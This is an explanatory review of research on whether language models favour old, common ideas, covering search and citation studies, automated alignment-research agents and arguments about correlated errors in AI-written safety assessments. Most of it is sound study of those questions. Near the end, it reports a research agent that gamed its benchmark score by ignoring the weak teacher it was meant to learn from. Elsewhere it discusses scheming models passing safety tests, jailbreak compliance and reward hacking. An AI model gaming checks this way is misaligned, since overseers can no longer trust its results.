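Suppose a chemist asks an agent for the best way to predict how well a molecule dissolves. The agent's training data includes a method called Old, but not a better one, New, which appeared after its knowledge cutoff. If the agent searches for "Old solubility settings", it will mostly find tutorials and papers confirming that Old works, and it will recommend Old with up-to-date references. It can't search for New by name because it has never encountered the name, but a search for "solubility prediction comparison 2026" might find New right away.

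An agent can still find New if its first search misses it. A paper that introduces a method usually compares it with an established one, so a search for papers that claim to outperform Old could turn up New. The agent can also search by describing the problem. GPT-5 found one of the forgotten Erdős solutions this way, though it was searching for a solution to a precisely stated problem.

Search alone may also leave an agent's framing unchanged. In the citation tests, GPT-5.1 wrote no more contrasting citations with live search than without it.

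### Recent dates can mislead too

Models can also make the opposite mistake and favor newer passages when they sort search results. In a Waseda University study, *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), Fang, Tao and colleagues had seven models sort 100 passages by relevance to a query. They then added false publication dates one year apart, from January 1, 1926 for the top passage to January 1, 2025 for the lowest. When the models sorted the passages again, the top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of queries, and one passage moved 95 places.

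If the dates had completely reversed the order, the top ten would have become 90 years newer, so the average effect was small. Some of it may not come from the dates, because the top ten started with the oldest dates and any reshuffling could only make them newer. Fang and colleagues did not have the models sort the passages a second time without dates, which would have shown how much the order changes when no dates are added.

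A second test used pairs of passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The model first chose the more relevant one. The researchers then dated its choice 1980 and the other passage 2025, and asked again. The choice flipped in 9% of pairs for Qwen2.5-72B and 25% for Llama 3 8B, averaged across queries. This is stronger evidence, although the test didn't include a comparison with the same date on both passages. Choosing the newer of two equally relevant passages is also a sensible tiebreaker. Larger models were generally less affected. All seven models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

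A model can favor old ideas when it answers from memory and new pages when it sorts search results. From memory, it has to produce the options itself, and common ones come up first, while in a search it is given the options, often with dates. Neither tendency cancels the other. An agent might search for Old because it can recall the name, then choose the newest page about Old. A 2026 tutorial on the old method would then rank above the 2024 paper that introduced its replacement.

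### Dates in the question

A date in the question is more useful than a date on a document, because it specifies which period the answer should describe. Hossain and colleagues tested this on cases where a model had learned both the old and the new holder of a post but favored the old one. Putting a date before the question produced the newer name in 61% to 81% of these cases, depending on the model. These figures somewhat overstate the effect, because the researchers had selected cases in which a dated question already favored the newer name.

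The same study also tested shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that a date normally moves it. This brought out the newer name in 29% to 62% of cases, so it worked less well than writing the date. A detector meant to identify which questions needed help scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without a reliable way to tell when a model will give an outdated answer, it makes sense to state the date every time.

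The models were small. A date will probably help less with research methods than with terms of office, because methods rarely have an official start and end.

### Asking for several answers

A model that always gives the same first answer may be able to produce others. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes Verbalized Sampling, in which a model lists answers with a probability for each and software picks one at random using those probabilities. This can select a less common answer, whereas ten separate requests might return the most common one ten times.

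The probabilities may add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared this method with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions that have many. In lists of up to 50 answers, GPT-4o covered 89.8% of the possibilities with the plain request and 68.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For the smaller Llama 8B, the figures were 88.6% and 79.2%. Most of the difference came from where the instructions were placed. In either position, adding the probabilities changed GPT-4o's coverage by less than six percentage points.

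Asking a model for a plain list is therefore a reasonable way to find methods that it has learned but would not list first. This can't reveal a method the model has never learned, and a list of ten may contain only old methods.

Running several agents is a more expensive way to get variety, and it works poorly if they all have the same instructions. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents with identical prompts wrote 200 proposals for improving a small language model's training, but the effective number of distinct proposals was only 41. Agents with different specialist roles wrote 91 proposals, with an effective number of 74. Chen, Tong and colleagues report in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that stronger, more heavily post-trained models bring diminishing gains in variety, so a better model may not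 solve the problem.

Working from the literature in small steps can also help. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), an agent started with a graph of concepts and relations from earlier papers and edited it over several rounds. Its proposals scored higher for novelty of method than proposals from a single prompt. They were not significantly more novel than those of another agent built for generating ideas, but they were more feasible.

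### Does variety improve the results?

The best-known evidence that it does comes from Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025), in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?*. They analyzed 11,000 attempts by AI agents at 75 Kaggle machine learning competitions, where an agent earns a medal if its score would have placed high enough among the human entrants. For each run through the competitions, they measured how widely the agent's first ideas were spread over different kinds of model. This spread correlated at 0.57 with the share of attempts that won medals.

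The correlation could arise simply because better language models also produce more varied ideas. The runs formed two groups, with OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss models high on both measures and three weaker models low on both. The software around the model also affected how varied the ideas were. With one agent program, 70% of o3's first ideas proposed decision trees or convolutional networks, both long-established. With another, the two most common choices made up 38%.

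To test for a causal effect, Audran-Reiss and colleagues changed only the prompts of agents built on DeepSeek R1. The normal prompts encouraged variety, while the altered ones asked for similar ideas. On 22 competitions, the medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one agent program and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

About half of that loss came from two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The low-variety agents kept trying to use T5, an older Google language model, and running out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but variety helped partly by giving them other ideas to try when they couldn't carry one out. The altered prompts also dropped an instruction to vary the complexity of the ideas, which may account for some of the difference.

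*FML-bench* (2025), a benchmark of machine learning research tasks, found that agents using the same language model tended to do better if they explored more widely. But a 2026 version, which compared six agents on 18 tasks, found no significant link between how varied their exploration was and their final performance. Agents did better if they made progress early and kept exploring in a consistent direction.

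In the later study, repeatedly improving the best attempt so far tended to work better than searching more broadly when improvements were easy to find, and worse when they were rare. A researcher whose standard method has stopped improving may therefore benefit from a broader search. These studies support variety as a remedy for convergence, but none measured the age of the ideas, so they provide little evidence about whether variety leads agents to newer methods.

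### Training on what a field has rewarded

Developers could also train models to judge ideas better, but they need some record of which ideas were good. Two projects from March 2026 used different records. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They trained models on 720,341 pairs of papers, each pair from the same field and period, to predict from the titles and abstracts which paper had more citations. Training raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, slightly above GPT-5.4's 81.6%. The model did about as well on papers from 2025, which were newer than those in its training pairs.

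The team then used a smaller judge of this kind to train a model that proposes follow-up studies. Three other language models compared its ideas with those it produced before training. By majority vote, they chose the trained model's ideas for 81.5% of the papers, though nobody carried out any of the ideas.

Comparing papers from the same period removes the advantage older papers have from collecting citations for longer, so this training doesn't directly reward age. It still rewards popularity among papers of the same age, because the model learns to predict that popularity. The idea generator was also trained only on highly cited papers from 2025, so it learned to extend work that was already attracting attention. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that some important papers receive few citations at first. Mendel's paper, for example, was rarely cited in the 1870s, so a judge trained this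 way at the time would have learned to rate it poorly.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, used journal decisions instead. They reduced published articles from eight social sciences to short research pitches and trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published each article. Random guessing would score 25%. The best model for each field scored from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. In management, the best model scored 59.2%, compared with 41.6% for the majority vote of a panel of journal editors and editorial board members.

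Gong and colleagues argue that citations are a poor training target because they take years to accumulate and depend on the journal's prestige and the authors' networks. A journal's decision comes before any citations, so it can't simply reward a paper for being well known. But Gong and colleagues warn that their models may inherit a bias toward incremental work and dominant approaches from editors and reviewers. The tiers also describe journals rather than individual papers, and the data exclude ideas that no journal published.

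Gong and colleagues also tested how quickly such judgment goes out of date. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on articles published after June 2025, compared with 58.3% for one trained on more recent articles. The difference is 14 pitches out of 120, and the older training set was also about a quarter smaller. The model trained on older articles put too many pitches in the top tier. The researchers attribute this to rising standards, which a model won't pick up unless it is retrained.

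Both targets would therefore reinforce what a field already likes, though citations would do so more directly than journal decisions. A third option is to reward ideas that work. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning on machine learning competitions to train a small model to suggest ideas to a coding agent. On 51 new tasks, the trained model raised the average score from 53.2 to 58.4, on a scale where 100 is the best human result. An unpopular idea can earn full reward in such training. However, each evaluation run lasted at most an hour, and few research ideas can be shown to work that quickly.

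### What a researcher can do today

The easiest step is to put the date in the question, as in "As of December 2026, which methods do specialists recommend for this?" Hossain and colleagues' results and the Vietnamese test both support this, but adding a date won't give the model information published after its training cutoff.

The second step is to supply current documents. Documentation helped models use library updates, and giving GPT-4 the 2024 guidelines made its advice on hepatitis B more current. Full passages are better than a one-line summary, given how Fouilhé and colleagues' models responded to fluent text. Having the model list every condition the document sets for using the method also helps, because models in the medical tests often left some out.

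At least one search for those documents should describe the task without naming any method. If a model sorts the results, Fang and colleagues' experiment suggests checking the order by removing the dates and sorting again. A page that drops sharply may have ranked high only because it looked new.

Third, a researcher can ask what has replaced the suggested method, then ask about each recent alternative by name. GPT-4o, for example, dropped the pytz library once Lin, Liu and Bao told it that pytz was deprecated. The researcher can also include an alternative known to be worse, to check that the model isn't just agreeing with whatever is named. Every recent paper the model names needs checking, since Naser's audit found more invented references among recent work.

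The last step is to run the old and new methods on the same data, with the same effort spent on tuning each. One run of each is rarely enough. Suppose the new method is 2 points better on average, but each method's score has a standard deviation of 2 points between runs. The old method would score higher about 24% of the time with one run of each, and about 1% of the time when averaging ten runs of each.

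If an agent tests the new method, a poor result may only mean that the agent implemented it badly. In *MLRC-Bench* (2025), giving GPT-4o agents good ideas from recent papers and top competition entries did not consistently improve their results. So the agent should first reproduce a published result with the new method. The researcher should also check which method the final code uses, in case the agent has gone back to the old one, as the Hanabi agent did.

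## What happens when models do alignment research?

In experiments from 2026, AI agents doing alignment research mostly used established methods or combinations of them, and agents working in parallel often settled on the same few. They still outscored human researchers on problems with a numerical measure of success. None of these experiments directly tested for a preference for old ideas, because the agents never had to choose between an older, much-discussed method and a newer one already shown to work better.

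### Nine agents and one problem

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes a team of automated alignment researchers (AARs), AI agents that propose, run and analyze alignment experiments with little human direction. The agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of a problem people may face if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

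A weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. The stronger model might just learn to copy the mistakes. Ideally, it uses what it already knows to do better than its teacher. The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

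The best possible score is the student's score when trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the student reaches 65%, and the best possible score is 80%, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25.

In this study, the teacher had about 0.5 billion parameters and the student about 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days (800 agent-hours) and reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents shared findings and code, but each began with a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as reweighting the training data or using interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity.

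The comparison favors the agents. They had much more working time, could build on the researchers' code, and could submit predictions for scoring without limit. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring made the test set more like a practice set. The researchers were also tuning existing methods, so their score of 0.23 reflects the performance of those methods more than what people could have invented.

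A second team of nine agents received no separate starting points. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the study, reports that these agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost triple the researchers' score, a little under 0.69. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and found that this team concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The same skew appeared when they had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and extra rounds of sampling and debate reduced it but did not remove it.

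A knowledge gap probably doesn't explain the choice of self-training. A vague hint was enough to start agents built on the same model in other directions, so the model must already have contained some knowledge of them. The agents may have converged on self-training because the model favors ideas that appear often in its training data, or for some other reason. Telling these apart would require counting how often self-training and its rivals appear in the training corpus. Self-training may also be a reasonable first choice, given how far the second team got with a narrow set of ideas. Some of the difference between the teams could also be luck, since each condition had only one team.

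During development, Wen and colleagues also noticed that agents that had to query a shared database of one another's findings used simple keywords, even when the search tool could do more. Agents did better with a copy of all the findings in their own workspace, where they could come across results they would not have known to look for. These trials were preliminary, but they fit the evidence that an agent's first query limits what it finds.

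### What the agents came up with

The agents' methods were largely new combinations of known parts. One of the best had a PGR of 0.93. Without using labels, it first searches the strong model's internal activity for a pattern that separates right answers from wrong ones. It gives more weight to training examples where this pattern agrees with the weak teacher. It then makes small random changes to the model and favors those that make its answers confident and consistent when the two chatbot replies swap places. Finally, it combines the predictions of 16 models trained this way.

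Another method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, trains the student on corrected labels, and uses the student's predictions to correct the labels again. It relies on expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure from the 1970s.

Wen and colleagues describe most of the agents' ideas as intuitive and simple but call a few "alien", such as a method that keeps the half of the training examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation of the data. This is only an impression, because they did not rate the ideas against earlier literature. They also report that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. With a score to guide them, agents can go well beyond the standard methods, sometimes in directions that experienced researchers would have passed over.

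The results transferred unevenly. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on a mathematics task and 0.47 on a coding task. Anthropic reports that the agents' second-best method reached 0.75 on the mathematics task but lowered performance on the coding task.

Anthropic also reports that the most effective method gave no statistically significant improvement on Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's production training system; the gain was half a point. The technical account by Wen and colleagues identifies this method as the one that scored 0.78, so the top-scoring method may never have been tested at that scale. They tried only one idea, and they suspect that their simple way of reading the model's preferences explains the weak result.

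This is a reason to give established methods some credit. A well-known method has usually worked for several groups on several models, but the agents' methods had succeeded on only one small pair of models. Wen and colleagues warn that agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they are given.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of misbehavior. These included deception, power seeking, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training).

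For each failure, four agents first wrote a shared survey of the literature. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, chose a method, and wrote a short paper about it that cited at least five earlier works. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks.

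A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. For example, raising a result from 0.60 to 0.70 closes a quarter of the gap. The program combined these scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. It also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The share of the gap that the best methods closed ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flawed measure of success. These methods also improved results on benchmarks the agents had not seen. In most cases, they improved results in Petri too, an auditing tool that has another model invent scenarios to provoke the bad behavior.

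For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. Each had published on at least one of the failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, and a trial run might have revealed the problem.

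### Established methods, with additions

The agents concentrated heavily on a few methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one answer over another, and most of these used a version published in 2023. For jailbreaks, the agents combined ordinary safety training with a 2024 technique that edits the internal pattern behind a model's refusals.

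Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the influence of the dominant literature. That is plausible, but the experiment can't show where the influence came from. All five agents on a team read the same survey, which could have narrowed their choices even if the model had no preference. The agents also saw one another's scores and had reason to copy the highest-scoring approach.

The popular choice was sometimes a good one. In reruns on sycophancy, agents restricted to standard training on sample answers closed at most 6.0% of the gap. They closed up to 18.7% when they could also train the model to match its own unpressured answers, and 26.4% with no restrictions. The best unrestricted method combined two established techniques, this self-imitation and activation steering, which shifts a model's internal activity in a chosen direction. The reruns did not include a recent rival method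 that the agents had neglected.

Agents also abandoned a familiar method when another scored better. On jailbreaks and on concealing uncertainty, they switched from standard training to preference optimization about halfway through. They would have had less reason to switch on an open-ended project without a quick score.

Chen and colleagues measured novelty by having three Claude models search the literature and give each idea two ratings from 1 to 100, one for how much it differed from earlier work and one for how surprising it would be to a researcher who knew that work.

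| Ideas | Difference from earlier work | Surprise |
|---|---|---|
| 30 human ideas | 45 | 42 |
| 30 typical agent ideas | 37 | 33 |
| 7 winning agent ideas | 42 | 36 |

On the surprise scale, 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and 41 to 60 means a less obvious adaptation of them. The typical agent idea was rated about nine points lower, and so more conventional, than the typical human one. The human baseline makes this comparison useful, but the judges were models from the same family as the agents. The scale also measures novelty, not age, so an unusual combination of old techniques would get a high rating.

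A published pair of ideas, one from a researcher and one from an agent, gives a small glimpse of how recent the agents' sources were. Both ideas aim to reduce deception in a small model, Gemma 2 2B, by training it to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The researcher cites an October 2025 paper that had already tested this principle on the same model. The agent doesn't cite that paper, and the newest works in its list went online in spring 2024, although it dates one of them 2025.

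The agent's method still scored higher than the researcher's, and the median year of the works cited is 2023 in both lists. One comparison also isn't enough to establish a pattern. Elsewhere in the study, an agent working on sycophancy found research from 2025 and 2026 and added it to the shared survey. Models may also have influenced the human proposals, since the rules allowed researchers to use AI assistants to look for papers.

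### Requiring more surprising ideas

The agents could produce less conventional ideas when they had to. Chen and colleagues repeated the work on sycophancy and power seeking, but let the agents test an idea only if a Claude model rated it above 60 for surprise. The winning idea's surprise rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking.

On the benchmarks, the share of the gap closed rose from 23% to 34% for sycophancy and stayed at 41% for power seeking. In the Petri audits, the more surprising method was much safer on power seeking but worse on sycophancy, where it was only slightly better than the untrained model.

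This result comes closest, of the evidence from the two projects, to showing how much conventional choices lower scores. If the agents' defaults had clearly been the best available, forbidding them should have lowered the scores. But each failure had only one run under the new rule. When Chen and colleagues repeated sycophancy runs under identical conditions, the results varied by more than the differences they were trying to measure in other tests, and some of those differences were about as large as this 11-point gain. The rule also selected for surprising ideas, so the winning ones weren't necessarily based on newer research.

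### Starting from a researcher's idea

If agents lean toward familiar methods, a human idea might help by giving them a different starting point. Chen and colleagues gave 30 new agent teams one human idea each and told them to implement it faithfully, then improve it or move on. These teams did about as well as 30 others that chose their own direction. Both groups read the same kind of literature survey, so the experiment tested who should choose the direction, not whether agents need human research at all.

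A further test, on jailbreaks, compared teams given no human idea, teams whose five agents shared one idea, and teams whose five agents each had a different idea, with seven runs of each. The teams with five ideas started out more varied, with an effective number of 3.7 families of methods, compared with 2.8 for teams sharing one idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were down to about 1.3 of the eight families. The teams with no human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

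This seems to conflict with the April experiment, in which different starting points helped a great deal. The April suggestions were vague and left the agents to work out the details, while the August ideas were complete proposals. In the April project, giving agents specific ideas in advance also worked much worse than giving them general directions. The two projects used different models and problems as well. The August test had seven runs of each kind and the April comparison had one, so the April benefit is less certain.

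The August project also included a trial on a much larger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap in Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released model. That is more encouraging than the April trial on Claude Sonnet 4, but the agent could only create training data and could not choose the training method, so the trial did not test which methods it would have favored.

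### Predicting the next experiment

Both AAR projects gave agents a score to improve. Much alignment research has no such score, so a researcher has to judge which experiments are worth running. An experiment posted online in July 2026 tested this judgment in models by hiding parts of four recent alignment papers. Seven models received each paper's main finding and proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged which proposals matched the hidden experiments.

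The results depended more on the paper than on the model. Together, the models recovered all eight hidden findings from one paper but only two of seven from another. The five they missed all concerned inoculation prompting, a technique in which training prompts request a bad behavior so that the model is less likely to show it afterwards. Even after reading one of these five findings, three of the models usually recovered at most one or two of the others.

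Naming the technique may have helped so little because the models lacked knowledge, but the missing experiments may also have been hard for anyone to guess, and no researchers attempted the same task. As in IdeaTaste, the score measures agreement with researchers, not quality. It also doesn't record whether the models' proposals were older or more common than the hidden experiments.

Commenters raised further problems. The original post excluded two models from part of the analysis because they supposedly remembered one of the papers, but one of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had come out two months before the paper did. The author admitted to reporting the wrong cutoff dates and to relying on the models' own claims to recognize the papers. When models were later asked to name each paper's authors, none showed any sign of remembering that paper. One commenter thought it would be better to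 ask about the papers' contents, but worried more about the small number of papers and whether the prompts had brought out the models' full ability. They also doubted that most papers have follow-up experiments predictable enough to grade.

### Judging other people's proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two alignment research proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that the same researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

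Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researcher's choice 60% of the time, and the other 18 models agreed 41% to 59% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree 77% of the time. Each model's margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even Fable 5 is barely distinguishable from guessing. If all 19 models had guessed at random, the best score would have averaged about 57% to 60%, depending on how much their guesses changed between the two versions of the prompt. Fable 5's result is probably not all luck, because its score rose from 48% to 60% as its reasoning effort increased.

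The human figure is also uncertain, ranging from 70% to 82% depending on which pairs the limit removes. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. One researcher supplied the preferred answer for 38 of the 92 pairs, so a model's score partly measures how well it matches that person's taste.

In an appendix to the study, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel relative to the existing alignment literature. These ratings correlated with the researchers' choices at 0.36 to 0.51, so researchers tended to prefer the proposals that the models rated as more novel. The ratings correlated with the models' own choices at only −0.22 to 0.12, even though the models had read the same scoring guide as the researchers, which included instructions to penalize proposals that added nothing to a widely read paper.

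This resembles the finding that models can rank programming languages sensibly and then use a different one. The models seem to have recognized novelty, at least as researchers see it, but to have given it little weight in their choices rather than counting it against an idea. If they had preferred old ideas, the correlations between novelty and their choices would have been clearly negative. Only Claude Opus 5 came close, at −0.22, and that could easily be chance because there were so few pairs and many of them shared a proposal.

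The test covers a narrow range of ideas, since one model wrote all the proposals. The researchers' preference for novelty might also be a mistake, because the study did not carry out any of the proposals to see which worked.

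## What would the preference do to automated alignment research?

A preference for familiar ideas would do the most harm in alignment research that no experiment or proof can check, such as deciding which dangers to look for or whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe. Where a trustworthy test exists, agents can start from a poor idea and still find a better one. The experiments with automated alignment researchers did not establish that models have this preference, so the argument for concern is conditional:

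1. Text about alignment is scarce, and much of it describes older AI systems.
2. Models that lean toward common ideas will therefore tend to see alignment problems in outdated ways.
3. Copies of one model, and to some extent different models, will make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence.
4. Models will also help to judge the research, and will tend to miss mistakes that they would have made themselves.
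5. For some of the most important questions, no quick test will expose the mistakes.

If all of this is true, thousands of AI-written papers could contain the same mistaken view of a new AI system, and its developer could release the system believing it was safe.

### Little text, much of it about older systems

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) lists a shortage of data among the obstacles. Alignment is a young field, so developers have few examples of good work to train on and few experts who can rate a model's attempts. Those experts also disagree about which research is good. *Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* adds that public papers and posts show little of the step-by-step work behind them. A model can therefore learn the field's conclusions more easily than it can learn how researchers reached them or why they gave up on other ideas.

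In 2024, a researcher on the mathematical and philosophical side of alignment reported finding Claude and GPT-4 useful for programming but not for technical safety questions, on which they produced "garbage", mostly agreeing with the researcher and repeating the researcher's own points. The difference was puzzling because both tasks involve turning a loose description into a formal one. One reader blamed a lack of training text on such a specialized subject. The researcher suggested that models might instead help beginners more than experts, and so seemed more useful for programming because the researcher was weaker at it. Models have improved greatly since then, so the report is evidence only of a problem in 2024. The shortage of training text affects only part of the field, since much alignment work is ordinary machine learning, about which there is plenty of text.

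The same researcher noticed that Claude kept proposing constitutional AI, a training method based on written principles, as the answer to almost any alignment problem, even when Claude's arguments for it made little sense. Anthropic had trained Claude with this method and taught Claude about it. So a model may favor an idea because of how its developer trained it, not because the idea is common in the corpus. If one company's models did most of the world's alignment research, this favoritism could matter as much as the age of the literature.

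Published research can also give a model an outdated picture of what AI can do. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the tests, using an index on which GPT-5 scores 150. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, which is more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag grew by about 4 points a year, and in early 2026 the most common main models in the papers were still GPT-4o and GPT-4.

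The exact size of the lag is uncertain. Most papers don't give the date of their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually assumed the tests were run 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median lag was only 3.52 points.

The wording of these papers may affect a model that learns from them more than the lag does. An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the particular model tested. A sentence such as "AI struggles with legal reasoning" stays in the corpus after it stops being true, and nothing nearby shows which model it describes. An agent that had learned from many such sentences might design a safety test for a weaker system than the one it had to test.

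The audit did not cover alignment research, so it supports this part of the argument only by analogy. The median lag was 3.09 points in scientific reasoning, perhaps the most similar field it covered. Conclusions drawn from tests of an old model can also still hold. Gringras and Salahshoor found no significant link between negative conclusions and older models, and they did not repeat any of the tests on newer models.

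### Why a hundred reports can be worth two

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute make the fullest case that shared mistakes could undermine automated alignment research. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps decide whether the next is safe to release. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own). They argue that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents is trying to sabotage the work.

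One reason is that evidence from similar agents overlaps. Copies of a model share weights and training data, and their papers may rely on the same methods and assumptions. A preference for familiar ideas would be one cause of this overlap, although Bowkis and colleagues don't single it out.

Suppose that n reports estimate the same quantity, that each report's error has a variance of σ², and that the errors of any two reports have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has a variance of

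σ²(ρ + (1−ρ)/n)

Each error behaves like the sum of a shared part, with variance ρσ², and a separate part, with variance (1−ρ)σ². Averaging mostly cancels the separate parts but leaves the shared part unchanged. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the average of 100 reports has a variance of 0.505σ². The average of two independent reports has a variance of 0.5σ², so the 100 reports carry about as much information as two independent ones.

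If 100 reports each estimate how often a model deceives its users, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points, their average will typically be wrong by 1 point if their errors are independent. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the average will typically be wrong by 7 points.

The table gives the number of independent reports that would be as informative, which is n/(1 + (n−1)ρ).

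| Correlation between errors | 10 reports | 100 reports | 1,000 reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The number can never exceed 1/ρ, however many reports the agents write.

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has a 10% chance of scheming before testing. Each paper describes a test that a safe model always passes and a scheming model passes half the time, and the new model passes all ten. If the tests are independent, its chance of scheming falls to about 0.01%. But suppose there is also a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test. The chance of scheming is then about 1%,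 a hundred times higher, even though every paper reported its test accurately.

The closest measurements of such correlations come from models that act as judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. They made ten judges from five small open models by giving each model two kinds of prompt. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Adding a second version of one judge, trained in the same way from a different random seed, raised this effective number by only 0.11.

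Stronger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes overlapped more. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, even though they come from three different companies. Wrong reference labels could explain some of this correlation, because accurate judges would all be marked wrong on the same pairs. If 4% of the labels were wrong, that alone could produce a correlation of nearly 0.5.

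*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. The Decoder's *Language models tend to favor other LLMs that make mistakes* reports on a study of more than 130 models, in which LLM judges favored models whose mistakes resembled their own. A model that reviews a similar model's paper may therefore approve of the mistakes it should catch. Judging research is also harder than choosing between two answers. In the TASTE experiment, even the best model barely beat guessing at picking the alignment proposal that researchers preferred.

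Mixing different kinds of model helps somewhat, but only if the added models are good enough judges. When Hossain, Yousefi and Lim added five small open judges to six leading models, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

### Which mistakes would an experiment catch?

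Shared mistakes do less damage when something soon exposes them. Carlsmith divides research according to how people can evaluate it:

| How people evaluate the work | Example in alignment | What happens to a poor first idea |
|---|---|---|
| One number measures success | Reducing a model's sycophancy on a benchmark | A method with a better score replaces it, provided that the score measures the right thing |
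| Experiments or formal proofs test it | Working out what part of a network does | Later results can contradict it |
| People can only think and argue about it | Deciding which threats matter, or how to combine the evidence that a model is safe | It can survive for as long as people find it convincing |

Carlsmith calls the last kind conceptual research and worries most about automating it, because people have a poor record of settling such questions. The label depends on what tests are available, not on how original the work is. Carlsmith doesn't count Einstein's theory of relativity as conceptual research, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because physicists could test its predictions.

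In both projects, the automated alignment researchers had a score to improve, but agents can cheat to raise a score. One agent in Anthropic's project noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually right. It told the strong model to choose that answer and ignored the weak teacher, whose guidance the experiment was meant to study. The researchers caught this and disqualified the result.

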